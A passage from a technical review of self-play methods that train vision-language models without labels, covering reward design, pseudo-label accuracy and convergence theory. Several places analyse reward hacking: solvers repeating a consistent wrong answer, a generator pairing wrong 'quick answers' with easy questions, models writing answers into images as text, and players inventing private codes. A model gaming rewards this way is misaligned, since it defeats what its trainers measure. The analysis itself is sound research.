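| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 45.8 | 51.3 |

The two Qwen models still improve by a wide margin, but the 2.1-point gain reported for MiMo-VL-7B becomes a loss of 1.1 points. As with R-Zero, an untrained generator is enough to produce much of the Qwen gains.

Nearly half of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, HallusionBench, where its score rose from 32.8 to 90.5. The benchmark uses yes-or-no questions to test whether a model reports things that are not in the image. Random guessing would score about 50 on such questions, so the untrained model may have lost points for the form of its answers as well as for misreading the images.

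### When the most common answer is wrong

Both systems depend on the solver's vote, which can mislead them. For example, a photograph might show seven bottles on a shelf, one of them half hidden. If the generator asks how many bottles there are and the solver answers 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, the vote picks 6, which is wrong.

The pseudo-label is 6, with an agreement of 0.6. The generator gets a reward of 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, close to the maximum, and the question passes the data gate. If the solver's answers split the same way during training, GRPO favors "6" over "7", as it favored the wrong answer in the mug example from Heakl and colleagues. Every "6" is a false agreement, meaning that it matches the pseudo-label but both are wrong, so the solver learns to overlook the hidden bottle.

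Now suppose the shelf holds six bottles and a jar, and the solver counts the jar as a bottle in some rollouts. The answers are again 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the generator again earns 0.8. This time the question is ambiguous, so practicing it will not make the solver better at counting.

The vote is also least reliable when the answers split evenly. Suppose only two answers are plausible and each rollout is right with probability p. A majority vote of five rollouts is then right 99% of the time at p = 0.9, 90% at p = 0.75, and 50% at p = 0.5, where the generator's reward peaks.

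Voting works much better when the mistakes are scattered, because a correct answer with four votes out of ten wins if the other six votes all go to different wrong answers. VisPlay probably benefited from this, since an estimated 72% of the pseudo-labels for its first-round questions were right, while the untrained model and the trained solvers answered between 39% and 49% of those questions correctly.

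Multiple-choice questions limit this benefit, because wrong answers can fall on only three options. They also make agreement look higher than it is. If a solver guesses at random ten times, the uncertainty reward averages about 0.80 for a question with four options and about 0.75 for a yes-or-no question. A generator could therefore earn most of the maximum reward with a question that has no answer. VisPlay's data gate would not remove such questions for having too little agreement, since the most popular of four options always gets at least 25% of the votes.

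One option is to measure difficulty from the solver's answers but take the correct answer from elsewhere. SPICE, a text system that Yu and colleagues describe, rewards its generator for a particular amount of variance in the solver's answers and takes the correct answer from a source document. An ambiguous question can still divide the solver's answers, but a common mistake is no longer treated as the correct answer. Applying this to photographs would require a comparable source of facts about each picture.

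### Falling label accuracy

The pseudo-labels became less accurate as training went on. R-Zero sampled 200 questions from each of its first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. It also made a second set of estimates with Gemini as the judge. VisPlay had its generator write questions about the same 200 images in each round and used ChatGLM-Flash to estimate how many labels were right.

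| Estimated share of correct pseudo-labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay, judged by ChatGLM-Flash | 72% | 65% | 61% | – |
| R-Zero, judged by GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| R-Zero, judged by Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

The levels are uncertain because the judges make mistakes and the two third-round estimates for R-Zero differ by 14 points. The decline is more credible because it appears with all three judges. The evidence is weakest for VisPlay, where the sampling error on the 11-point fall would be about 5 points with one question per image.

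Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. The solver from R-Zero's first round did score lower on later questions, with 59% on the first set and 47% on the third, but ambiguous or faulty questions would also lower its score. In VisPlay, the untrained model's accuracy fell by only 3 points between the first and third sets of questions, while label accuracy fell by 11 points. Harder questions may therefore explain only part of the decline.

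The solvers kept improving despite the errors, which suggests that GRPO can work even when many labels are wrong. Even so, R-Zero gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first round, when its labels were most accurate. A version that used one model for both roles had less accurate labels from the start, with 63% correct in the first round and 33% in the third. Its mathematics score peaked at 47.3, compared with 49.1 for separate models, before both versions declined. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

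### Graded rewards in EvoLMM

Thawakar and colleagues found that all-or-nothing rewards made training on images unstable because the solver's early answers varied widely. EvoLMM therefore rewards each answer according to its share of the votes, raised to the power 0.7, and deducts for long replies.

In the bottle example, each "6" would earn 0.6^0.7, or about 0.70, and each "7" would earn about 0.53. The wrong answer, "6", still earns more, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.17. Under GRPO the smaller gap would make no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation would give the same advantages as a reward of 1 or 0. EvoLMM instead uses REINFORCE and subtracts a running average of past rewards from each reward. If that average is 0.5, the update reinforces both answers, though "6" more strongly. If it is 0.6, the update reinforces "6" and discourages "7".

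The generator's reward depends on the entropy of the answers, H, which measures how widely they are spread:

generator's reward = exp(−(H − μ)² / 2σ²)

The reward is highest when H equals the target μ, and σ sets how quickly it falls on either side. Entropy depends on how the votes are split among all the answers, whereas R-Zero's reward depends only on the share that match the most common one. Votes of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both earn 0.8 in R-Zero, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, so EvoLMM can reward them differently. Ambiguity is still a problem, because the hidden bottle and the jar produce the same votes and therefore the same entropy.

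EvoLMM started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained only on unlabeled images, and gained up to about 3 points on visual mathematics benchmarks such as ChartQA and MathVista. But its reward depends entirely on agreement among the solver's answers, so the solver can raise its reward by giving the same wrong answer more consistently.

### Quick and reasoned answers in V-Zero

*V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for questions on which careful reasoning changes the answer. The generator writes a question with four options and, in the same reply, gives its own quick answer. The solver then reasons through the question ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and c is the share of the ten answers that match it.

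If the quick answer agrees with the pseudo-label, the generator earns the smaller of c and 1 − c. If they differ, it earns 0.5c. For example, if nine of the ten reasoned answers agree, the generator earns 0.1 when its quick answer matches them and 0.45 when it doesn't. The reward thus favors questions that look easy but need thought, even when the solver's vote is nearly unanimous. This resembles regret, with the reasoning solver as the stronger player.

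But the generator writes the quick answer itself. It could learn to attach a wrong quick answer to an easy question, and it would earn the highest reward, 0.5, if all ten reasoned answers agreed. Wang and colleagues argue that their design prevents reward hacking, but their argument covers only nonsensical questions and easy questions with a quick answer that is a real attempt.

The data gate also works against the reward. It keeps only questions with an agreement between 0.3 and 0.8, so a question on which all ten reasoned answers overturn the quick one earns the maximum reward but never reaches the solver's training set. The lower limit is meant to remove ambiguous questions, but it has no effect as long as every reply picks one of the four options, because one option then always gets at least three of the ten votes.

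Two rounds of training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on six benchmarks from 49.9 to 51.9. GRPO training with human annotations on the same images reached 50.8. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 0.7 points in the first round and did not improve further in the second.

These gains are not comparable with VisPlay's. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, V-Zero reports a score of 54.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model before training, while VisPlay reports 23.1. VisPlay's score after training, 38.3, is still well below V-Zero's score before training. Differences in how the teams ran the tests evidently affect these scores more than the training does.

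### Finding or drawing new images

A generator that works from a fixed collection of images can write questions only about what those images show. Active-Zero adds a model that searches for more images, but the images it finds do not come with reliable answers to the generator's questions.

*MM-Zero* adds a third model, the coder, to the generator and solver. The generator writes a description of a picture, an easy question with its answer, and a hard question without an answer. The coder turns the description into drawing code, which a program renders as an image. The solver answers both questions from the image alone.

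MM-Zero uses the easy question to check the drawing. If the description specifies a bar with a value of 40 and the solver reads 40 from the image, the coder has probably drawn that bar correctly. MM-Zero then trains the solver on the hard question, using the solver's most common answer as the pseudo-label. It relies on this vote even though the code that drew the image often contains the facts needed to work out the answer.

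For each successful image, the generator earns up to 0.5 for the easy question and up to 0.5 for an even split on the hard one. The reward for the easy question stops rising once the solver gets it right half the time. Without this cap, an easy question could earn twice as much as a hard one. When the researchers removed the cap, the models increasingly wrote the answers into the images as text. Qwen3-VL-8B's average over ten benchmarks then rose from 50.3 to 52.3, compared with 50.7 to 54.1 for the full method.

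The generator also loses reward if too many of its pictures are of the same type. Without this penalty, it drifted towards a few types that are easy to draw, such as histograms. The solver's average score rose to 51.7 in the first round but fell to 49.4 by the third, below its starting point. The largest drop was on ChartQA, from 76.6 to 68.8, even though many of the practice images were charts.

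With all the rewards in place, MiMo-VL-7B improved from 50.9 to 56.0. Qwen3-VL-8B kept improving, but only slightly, for two more rounds, reaching 54.5 according to the results table or 56.6 according to the text. Drawing quality limited the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Only about 40% of its attempts produced an image, compared with 70% for the larger models, so it had fewer questions to learn from.

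## What changes when the models play a game or edit the picture?

R-Zero, VisPlay and V-Zero train the solver on its own most common answer, which is often wrong. Some systems avoid this by asking about something the training program set up, such as which player received which picture. Others keep a question that people have already answered and let the generator change only the picture.

### A guessing game without an opponent

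An early version of the game approach was cooperative. In *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement*, Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues (2025) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash play a guessing game. The guesser saw four pictures, and the describer saw only one of them, the target. The guesser could ask the describer up to three questions before choosing a picture. The program had picked the target, so it could check the guesser's choice without labels.

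A guesser choosing at random would be right a quarter of the time. To remove lucky wins, the program repeated the final choice with the target in each of the four positions and kept the game only if the guesser was right every time. The questions and answers from the games it kept became ordinary training examples.

The model passed this test in 18.4% of 1,000 games, which produced just 275 question-and-answer pairs. Training on the successful games raised its accuracy on yes-or-no questions in VQAv2, a general benchmark, from 73.0% to 83.4%. Its accuracy on counting questions stayed at 56%.

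The two players win or lose together, so neither gains by making the game harder, and Konyushkova and colleagues had to set the difficulty themselves. Games with two pictures produced 879 pairs but a smaller improvement, to 81.3%. Games with eight pictures produced only 34 pairs and an accuracy of 77.1%.

Konyushkova and colleagues also used frames from robot videos and tested whether the model could tell if a robot had finished its task. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 69.5% after one round of training and 73.0% after two. But a control model that wrote and answered its own questions reached 67.0%, so most of the first-round gain did not require a game. They found that repeated rounds soon stopped helping, and warned that the players might learn to win by trivial means, such as asking about the color of single pixels or inventing a private vocabulary.

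### A spy with a blank picture

In *Vision-Zero*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned the guessing game into a contest. They are a different team from V-Zero's. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and they revised the game in a version dated March 2026.

The revised game follows the party game "Who Is the Spy?" One VLM plays every role. Four civilians see the same picture and a spy sees a blank one, and each player is told its role. In the clue stage, the players take turns describing the picture in one sentence. They can read earlier clues but not each other's reasoning. After two rounds of clues, only the civilians vote. Each one names a player as the spy or answers "n/a" if it can't tell.

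The spy has to work out the picture from what the others write. In one published example, three civilians mention a red cube and two small cubes nearby, all in front of a purple cylinder. The spy then writes that the red cube is in front of both the cylinder and the small cubes. None of the earlier clues had compared the red cube's position with that of the small cubes, so a voter has to look at the picture to know whether the spy is right. Civilians have to give enough detail to avoid looking like the spy, but not so much that they help the spy blend in.

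Vision-Zero's program can always score votes correctly because it assigned the blank picture to the spy. DUEL's labels are correct only if the generator reads the picture properly and follows its instructions. But nothing in Vision-Zero checks whether the clues are true. If the VLM tends to mistake dark green for blue, all four civilians may accept a clue that calls a dark green cube blue, and the player who gave it isn't penalized.

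### What each player earns

The rewards for clues depend on the votes. Let s be the number of votes for the spy, m the average number of votes per civilian, and v the number of votes that a particular civilian receives. With the published settings, the rewards are:

spy's reward = −0.1 × (s − m)

civilian's reward = 0.025 × (s − m) − 0.1 × (v − m)

Suppose three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for another civilian. Then s is 3, m is 0.25, and the spy's reward is −0.275. The civilian who received a vote gets −0.006, and the other three get 0.094 each. The civilians' rewards add up to 0.275, the amount the spy loses, so the clue stage is zero-sum.

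The spy has a harder task than the civilians, so a player's raw reward partly reflects the role it was given. Vision-Zero therefore keeps a running average of rewards for each role and subtracts it. If spies have been averaging −0.2, the spy in the example receives an advantage of −0.075 instead of −0.275. Without this subtraction, training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six reasoning benchmarks from 41.1 to 37.4, while the full method raised it to 44.1.

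A civilian earns 1 for a correct vote, −1 for a wrong one and −0.5 for "n/a". A vote with probability q of being correct earns 2q − 1 on average, which is more than "n/a" earns whenever q is above 25%. A blind guess among five players is right 20% of the time, so voting is better than "n/a" even on a weak suspicion.

GRPO trains the votes, treating the civilians in a game as the group. When all four civilians vote correctly, there is no learning signal, so the voters learn less as they improve unless the clues become harder to judge.

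### Alternating between clues and votes

Wang and colleagues' solution, Iterative Self-Play Policy Optimization (Iterative-SPO), trains a single model for a while on its clues, using the zero-sum rewards, and then on its votes, using the verifiable reward for naming the spy. Each update uses only clues or only votes.

Training only the votes or only the clues can stall. When voters train against fixed clues, the spy eventually becomes easy to find. When only the clues are trained, the rewards come from voters who do not improve at voting. If those voters cannot tell a spy's clue from a civilian's, their votes are a poor measure of which clues were good. Wang and colleagues found that models trained only to give clues improved slowly and levelled off early.

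Training starts with the votes. It switches to clues when voting accuracy reaches 90% and no more than 10% of answers are "n/a". It returns to votes when the error rate reaches 40% or half the answers are "n/a". The gap between these thresholds, together with a minimum of five updates per stage, keeps training from switching back and forth too quickly.

The published settings make the accuracy threshold slow to take effect. Accuracy is measured as a running average that starts at zero and gives each new batch a weight of 5%. Even if every vote were correct from the start, the average would need 45 updates to reach 90%, and the whole run lasts only 100 iterations. The settings also list a limit of 20 rounds before a forced switch, although the printed algorithm does not use it. If the code applies that limit, the first switch happens after 20 rounds, whatever the voters' accuracy.

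On LogicVista, a benchmark of 448 visual logic questions, alternating training scored 2 points higher than clue training alone and 1 point higher than vote training alone, or about nine and four more correct answers. The original model scored 47.2 and the main trained model 50.1, which suggests that vote training alone provides around two-thirds of the gain. The evidence that alternation helps is therefore modest, and the verifiable reward seems to matter more than the contest over clues.

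### Results and the role of image editing

Vision-Zero needs few pictures. Wang and colleagues trained three models, one on 2,000 computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, one on 1,000 charts and one on 1,000 real-world images. The average over the six reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.1 to 44.1, 43.9 and 44.1 respectively. The best competing method, ViGaL, which learns from the game Snake and a rotation puzzle, reached 43.0. Vision-Zero also improved InternVL3-8B from 34.7 to 36.5 and InternVL3-14B from 45.8 to 47.4.

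The three kinds of pictures produced almost the same gain in reasoning, so most of that gain probably comes from practice at weighing clues rather than from anything specific to the images. The choice of pictures mattered more on other tests, such as InfoVQA, which asks about infographics. The score there rose from 82.3 to 86.5 after training on charts but only to 82.5 after training on simple objects. Vision-Zero also avoided some of the damage that other training caused. On ChartQA, the original model scored 86.1. MM-Eureka, which was trained on human-labeled mathematics problems, scored 77.3, while the three Vision-Zero models scored between 86.3 and 87.2.

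Longer and larger games helped more, according to tests on the computer-drawn scenes:

| Game | Average of six reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 41.1 |
| Two civilians | 42.4 |
| Three civilians | 44.1 |
| Four civilians | 44.9 |
| One round of clues | 41.3 |
| Two rounds of clues | 44.1 |
| Three rounds of clues | 45.2 |

A single round of clues gave almost no improvement, perhaps because the voters had too little to compare. The main results match the run with three civilians, although the settings list four.

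It is less clear which game produced these numbers, but at least some probably come from the original game, in which the spy saw an altered copy of the civilians' picture. Wang and colleagues list their reliance on image editors as a limitation, though a game with a blank picture needs no editor. The printed training command names a spot-the-difference dataset, and the InternVL3 scores have not changed since the first version of the paper. The appendix also describes the original game. For the simple scenes, a program changed the color and shape of two objects and redrew the scene. Image editors could not alter charts reliably, so GPT-4o converted each chart into a data file and swapped two attributes, and a plotting program drew the new chart.

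The two games exercise different skills. A spy with an altered copy of the picture has to look at it and work out from the clues where it might differ from the original, while a spy with a blank picture can only read the clues.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of bad edits by replacing 10% of the altered pictures with blank ones and another 10% with exact copies of the civilians' picture. The average was 43.9 with these failures and 44.1 without them. The edited game can therefore tolerate a fair number of bad edits, but they did not test a game in which every spy sees a blank.

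### An editor that tries to mislead the solver

*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AOT (Adversarial Opponent Training), a system in which the generator edits the picture. AOT starts with a picture, a question about where objects are or how they relate, and a known answer. The generator is an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, and the solver is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The editor tries to alter the scene so that the solver gets the question wrong while the correct answer stays the same. The two models do different jobs and do not start as copies of each other, so this is self-play only in a loose sense.

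An editor rewarded for every wrong answer could simply erase the object in question. AOT guards against this with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two image patches and equals 1 when they are identical. The dataset includes a box around each object that the question mentions. A program compares the contents of each box before and after the edit, and the editor's reward depends on the result:

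| Result of the edit | Editor's reward |
|---|---|
| Similarity falls below 0.3 in any box | 0 |
| All boxes pass, and the solver is right at least once in two attempts | 0.2 |
| All boxes pass, and the solver is wrong twice | 1 |

The middle reward level gives the editor a training signal before it can fool the solver. If none of its edits succeed but some damage the objects, the harmless edits still get a higher reward, so training favors leaving the objects intact. Requiring two wrong answers adds little, because the solver always picks its most probable token in this test and should nearly always repeat its first answer.

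The similarity check cannot guarantee that the answer stays the same. A threshold of 0.3 allows a lot of change inside a box, and the check doesn't cover anything outside the boxes. For example, if the question is whether a bicycle is to the left or right of a boat, adding a second bicycle on the other side of the boat would leave both original objects intact but make the question ambiguous. Bao and colleagues screened for duplicate objects when they prepared the original pictures, but the editor's reward has no such test.

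This reward is highest when the solver fails, unlike the difficulty rewards that peak when it succeeds half the time. AOT controls difficulty later, with a gate on the training data. The solver answers each edited question ten times, this time with random sampling, and the picture enters the training set only if three to seven answers are correct. R-Zero's gate uses the same range but checks answers against a pseudo-label, while AOT checks them against a known answer. If the solver gets all ten answers wrong, the edit can still earn the editor the maximum reward, but the solver never trains on it.

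The solver earns 0.8 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for putting it in the requested format. The two models take turns training for three rounds.

### How much the edited pictures add

As a control, Bao and colleagues trained a solver on data without adversarial edits. The table compares this solver with AOT on four benchmarks. VStar tests the perception of small details, the two versions of HRBench use high-resolution images, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not there.

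| Solver | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.01 | 64.12 | 64.88 | 77.12 |
| Clean data | 74.79 | 71.75 | 70.62 | 79.75 |
| AOT, round 1 | 75.63 | 71.38 | 69.38 | 80.07 |
| AOT, round 2 | 77.31 | 72.00 | 69.88 | 80.35 |
| AOT, round 3 | 80.25 | 72.38 | 71.50 | 80.00 |

On HRBench-4K, AOT gained 8.26 points over the original model, but clean data alone gained 7.63, or 92% as much. Clean data alone produced a similar share of the gain on HRBench-8K and POPE. The edited pictures made a clear difference only on VStar, where AOT gained 9.24 points and clean data alone gained 3.78. The VStar scores are consistent with a test of 238 questions, so AOT's lead over clean data alone is 13 questions. VStar is also the benchmark closest to the training task, because the training pictures come from its collection of spatial questions.

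Clean data may work so well because the pictures were already difficult. Before training, Bao and colleagues used an image generator to extend each scene beyond its original borders. A solver that practices on these pictures has to find the relevant objects in a larger, busier scene, which is much like the task in HRBench.

After one round, AOT was only two questions ahead of the control on VStar and slightly behind it on both versions of HRBench. Its advantage appeared in later rounds, when the editor had improved but the solver had also trained for longer. Unless the control trained for just as long, some of the final lead may come from extra training.

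Tests on other models give stronger evidence that the edited pictures help. Bao and colleagues trained four other models, two from the Qwen3-VL family and two from Gemma 3, on the pictures made to mislead Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All four scored higher after training on the third-round pictures than on clean data, by 2.1 to 4.6 points on VStar and 1.6 to 4.0 on HRBench-4K. No editor had adapted to these models' weaknesses, so the pictures seem to expose problems that many VLMs share. A new solver can therefore benefit from AOT without a new contest.

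The gains on general benchmarks were smaller. The third-round solver scored 1.4 points higher than the clean-data control on BLINK, which tests basic visual perception, and 0.6 points higher on AI2D. AOT therefore did not make the model worse at other tasks, a common risk when training concentrates on one skill.

The difficulty gate had a larger effect than the similarity check, as tests with the second-round solver showed:

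| Training pictures | VStar | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| Solver right 3 to 7 times in 10 | 77.31 | 72.00 |
| All edited pictures | 76.47 | 70.75 |
| Easiest only | 76.47 | 71.00 |
| Hardest only | 73.11 | 69.88 |
| No similarity check on the training pictures | 77.31 | 70.75 |

Training only on the hardest pictures lowered the VStar score by 4.2 points and left the solver below the clean-data control. GRPO-style training gets little signal from pictures that the solver almost always gets wrong, and editing may also have removed the correct answer from some of the hardest pictures. The other differences on VStar are at most two questions. Removing the similarity check had no effect on VStar, perhaps because the editor had already been trained through its reward to leave the objects unchanged.

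### What each design takes from outside

None of these systems is fully self-contained. They differ in what people or other programs must supply:

| Design | Source of the correct answer | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Konyushkova and colleagues | The program chose the target picture | Unlabeled pictures, grouped so that the game is neither too easy nor too hard |
| Wang and colleagues, blank picture | The program chose the spy | Unlabeled or computer-drawn pictures |
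| Wang and colleagues, edited picture | The program chose the spy | The same pictures and a way to alter them, such as a drawing program or GPT-4o |
| Bao and colleagues | The dataset supplies the answer | Boxes around the objects, an image editor, and a 72-billion-parameter VLM to prepare the pictures |

The games need the least human work, and their answers are always correct. But those answers are about the game, and a model can give them without describing the picture correctly. AOT trains the solver directly on what a picture shows, but it needs a labeled question for every scene. The editor produces many versions of each scene so that the label can be reused, and each version is useful only if the original answer is still true.

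## Does theory promise that the two models settle down?

No theorem that researchers have applied to self-play guarantees that two networks trained against each other will settle down. Papers on self-play often appeal to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser could always win by switching. In the only equilibrium, each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability. A strategy that picks at random among several options is called a mixed strategy.

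A game can have an equilibrium that training never reaches. Even if training reaches one, the solver may still reason badly, because an equilibrium is defined only by rewards. For example, if a solver is rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers, as in EvoLMM, then always repeating the same wrong answer earns the maximum reward, and no change could raise it.

### Circling the equilibrium

A simple game shows how training can miss an equilibrium. One player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The point x = 0, y = 0 is an equilibrium because neither player can change the product alone.

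Suppose both players follow the gradient at the same time with a step size of 0.1. Then x falls by 0.1y and y rises by 0.1x. From x = 1 and y = 0, the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). The squared distance from the equilibrium after each step is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by about 1.64. The players spiral outward, circling the equilibrium roughly once every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent diverges in this game from any starting point where both players' values are nonzero.

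Many self-play systems train the two roles in turn, which changes the result. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) showed that players who take turns stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium if their steps are not too large, but they keep circling it without reaching it.

Daskalakis and colleagues studied a different correction, called optimism. Each player steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which partly anticipates the opponent's next move. They proved that this method reaches equilibrium in games like xy, where the payoff is linear in each player's choice. The table shows all three methods on the same game, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.

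| Method, with steps of 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both step at once, with optimism | 0.61 |

In self-play, training adjusts each player's network weights, which determine its strategy only indirectly. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) studied simple zero-sum games in which a smooth function turns each player's parameters into a strategy. They found that the players can still circle, or can get stuck where the function is flat, so that the gradient vanishes even though a better strategy exists. A run that gets stuck this way looks settled but has not reached an equilibrium of the underlying game.

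These results concern simplified games with exact gradients, so they don't prove that self-play between VLMs must circle. GRPO also penalizes drift from a frozen copy of the model, which can damp the motion. In the game xy, adding a penalty of 0.05x² for one player and 0.05y² for the other shrinks the players' distance from the equilibrium to 0.61 after 100 simultaneous steps. Those penalties pull the players towards the equilibrium, while GRPO's pulls a model towards its starting point, so the two models might come to rest somewhere between the equilibrium and where they began.

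### The average model and the last model

Many convergence guarantees apply to the average of all the strategies a player has used, not to the last one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player might use only rock for a while, then only paper, then only scissors. Over a full cycle the average is one third of each, which is the equilibrium strategy, even though the player is easy to beat at every moment.

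*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this pattern is common. It covers a broad family of learning rules in which a player favors the options that have done best so far, with a penalty that smooths the choice. When two such players meet in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all the options, their strategies repeatedly return close to the starting point, though their average strategies converge to the equilibrium. The proof treats time as continuous, so it does not include the outward spiral that finite steps cause.

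The guarantee for averages does not cover the final checkpoint of a self-play run. To use it, a team would have to keep every checkpoint and choose one at random for each question. Averaging the weights into a single network is not equivalent, because a network's behavior does not change in proportion to its weights. Even the average over checkpoints has a guarantee only in certain games. Flokas and colleagues proved that it recovers the equilibrium in some of the games they studied, but could not prove it for the rest.

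*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for language models. It recasts SPIN and similar methods as a game between the model and a reward function trained to distinguish human-written expert answers from the model's own. The theorem limits how much the two sides could still gain by switching to their best replies. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds.

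The theorem covers the average model and the average reward function over all rounds, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people evaluate the last model. They tested their own variant, which keeps rewards bounded, for three rounds on Qwen3-4B. The model's average score on four text benchmarks rose from 63.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.8 for SPIN, so the last model can do well even though the theorem doesn't cover it.

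This analysis is of limited use for the image systems. It assumes a supply of expert answers, and the equilibrium is good because the model imitates them. R-Zero, VisPlay and DUEL have no such answers.

### DUEL's four results

Qiu and colleagues support DUEL with four formal results. They first prove that the game between the generator and the solver has a Nash equilibrium and conclude that DUEL is "a stable adversarial learning framework rather than uncontrolled self-play".

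The proof uses a 1950 theorem by Irving Glicksberg, which guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies when the payoff varies continuously and each player's options form a closed and bounded set. In DUEL, an option is a complete setting of a network's weights. The game xy also meets these conditions if both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, but simultaneous steps still spiral away from its equilibrium. The existence of an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that training is stable.

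The equilibrium in DUEL may also require a random choice between whole networks, but training produces only one generator and one solver. In a simpler game, one player chooses x between 0 and 1 to make (x − y)² small, while the other chooses y in the same range to make it large. No pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by moving closer or further away. At equilibrium, x is one half and a coin toss decides whether y is 0 or 1, which corresponds to choosing a network at random in DUEL. A single network that samples its replies at random is not an exact substitute, because the solver's reward, as printed, depends on the probability its own network assigns to each reply.

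The next result concerns the main idea behind DUEL, that nearly identical claims force the solver to look at the image. Qiu and colleagues state it as

I ≥ H − h(δ)

Here H is the uncertainty about the solver's verdict given the two claims but not the image, I is how much of that uncertainty the image removes, and δ is the textual distance between the claims. The argument requires a function h that is zero when δ is zero and never decreases as δ grows. Then, for nearly identical claims, the image would have to account for almost all of the uncertainty.

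The printed proof defines h as H minus the uncertainty that language features resolve. According to the proof, those features resolve nothing at zero distance and more as the distance grows. So h equals H, not zero, at zero distance, and it does not increase with distance. When h equals H, the inequality only requires I to be at least zero, which is true of every solver.

Choosing a different h would not fix the result, because a solver that ignores the image and flips a coin is a counterexample. Its verdict has one bit of uncertainty, and the image removes none of it, but at zero distance the inequality would require the image to remove the whole bit.

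A weaker version of the idea is correct. If the wording of a claim gives no clue to whether it is true, a solver that ignores the image is right half the time, and one that is right 90% of the time must get at least 0.53 bits of information per verdict from the image. This version requires an accurate solver and two equally plausible claims, and similar wording guarantees neither. "The dog has four legs" and "The dog has nine legs" differ by one word, but a solver can reject the second without looking at the image. The best support for the idea is still the experiment in which DUEL lost its average gain when the generator wrote the false claim without seeing the true one.

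According to the third result, the generator will make ever smaller edits as the solver improves, so the tasks become harder at the right pace. The proof assumes that a smaller edit is always at least as hard to detect. But changing "seven bottles" to "seventy bottles" is a small edit that is easy to spot, while a complete rewording that moves a cup from one person's hand to another's may be hard to notice. The proof also assumes that the edited claim remains false, but this assumption fails when "taller" becomes "higher".

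Even if both assumptions held, the proof would not imply a gradual curriculum. Under the proof, a smaller edit always increases the generator's reward, whatever the solver's skill, so the generator's best move from the first step would be to make no edit at all. That would leave two identical claims with opposite labels. Qiu and colleagues cite the solver's rising win rate as evidence of a curriculum, but the win rate would also rise if the claims stayed equally hard and the solver got better at judging them.

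The remaining result is correct. The solver's reward does preserve a learning signal when all its verdicts agree, but that signal is not necessarily useful, as the earlier example of three wrong answers illustrates.

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues add that at equilibrium the solver should be equally accurate on true and false claims. They reason that if true claims were easier, the generator could gain by making them harder. But the generator gains by making any claim harder, whether or not the accuracies are equal, so unequal accuracies do not contradict equilibrium. The runs in which the solver rejected more and more true claims were not balanced.

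### A generator chasing a moving solver

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, offer a theory of why self-play might be unstable when the generator aims for questions of medium difficulty. Their evidence comes from text-only models. They describe each question by one number, its difficulty τ, and the solver by another, its ability φ. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(τ − φ))

This is one half when difficulty equals ability, and that is where the generator earns the most.

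Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the generator writes questions of difficulty 0.3. The solver gets 43% right, so the generator's update lowers the difficulty to 0.25. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 0.5. Questions of difficulty 0.3 would now be too easy, and the new ones are even easier.

| Question difficulty | Correct answers at ability 0 | Correct answers at ability 0.5 |
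|---|---|---|
| 0.30, before the generator's update | 43% | 55% |
| 0.25, after the update | 44% | 56% |

Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal, which they call a structural instability, happens whenever the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability and the generator's step is small enough. But the theorem covers only a single update. In the next round the generator receives a new gradient, which points towards harder questions. A generator that can move as fast as the solver improves would stay close to its target, with some delay. The model explains why difficulty might fluctuate, but it can't explain why a run would collapse, because it assumes that the solver's ability changes by a fixed amount whatever questions it practices on and so leaves out the harm that bad questions could do.

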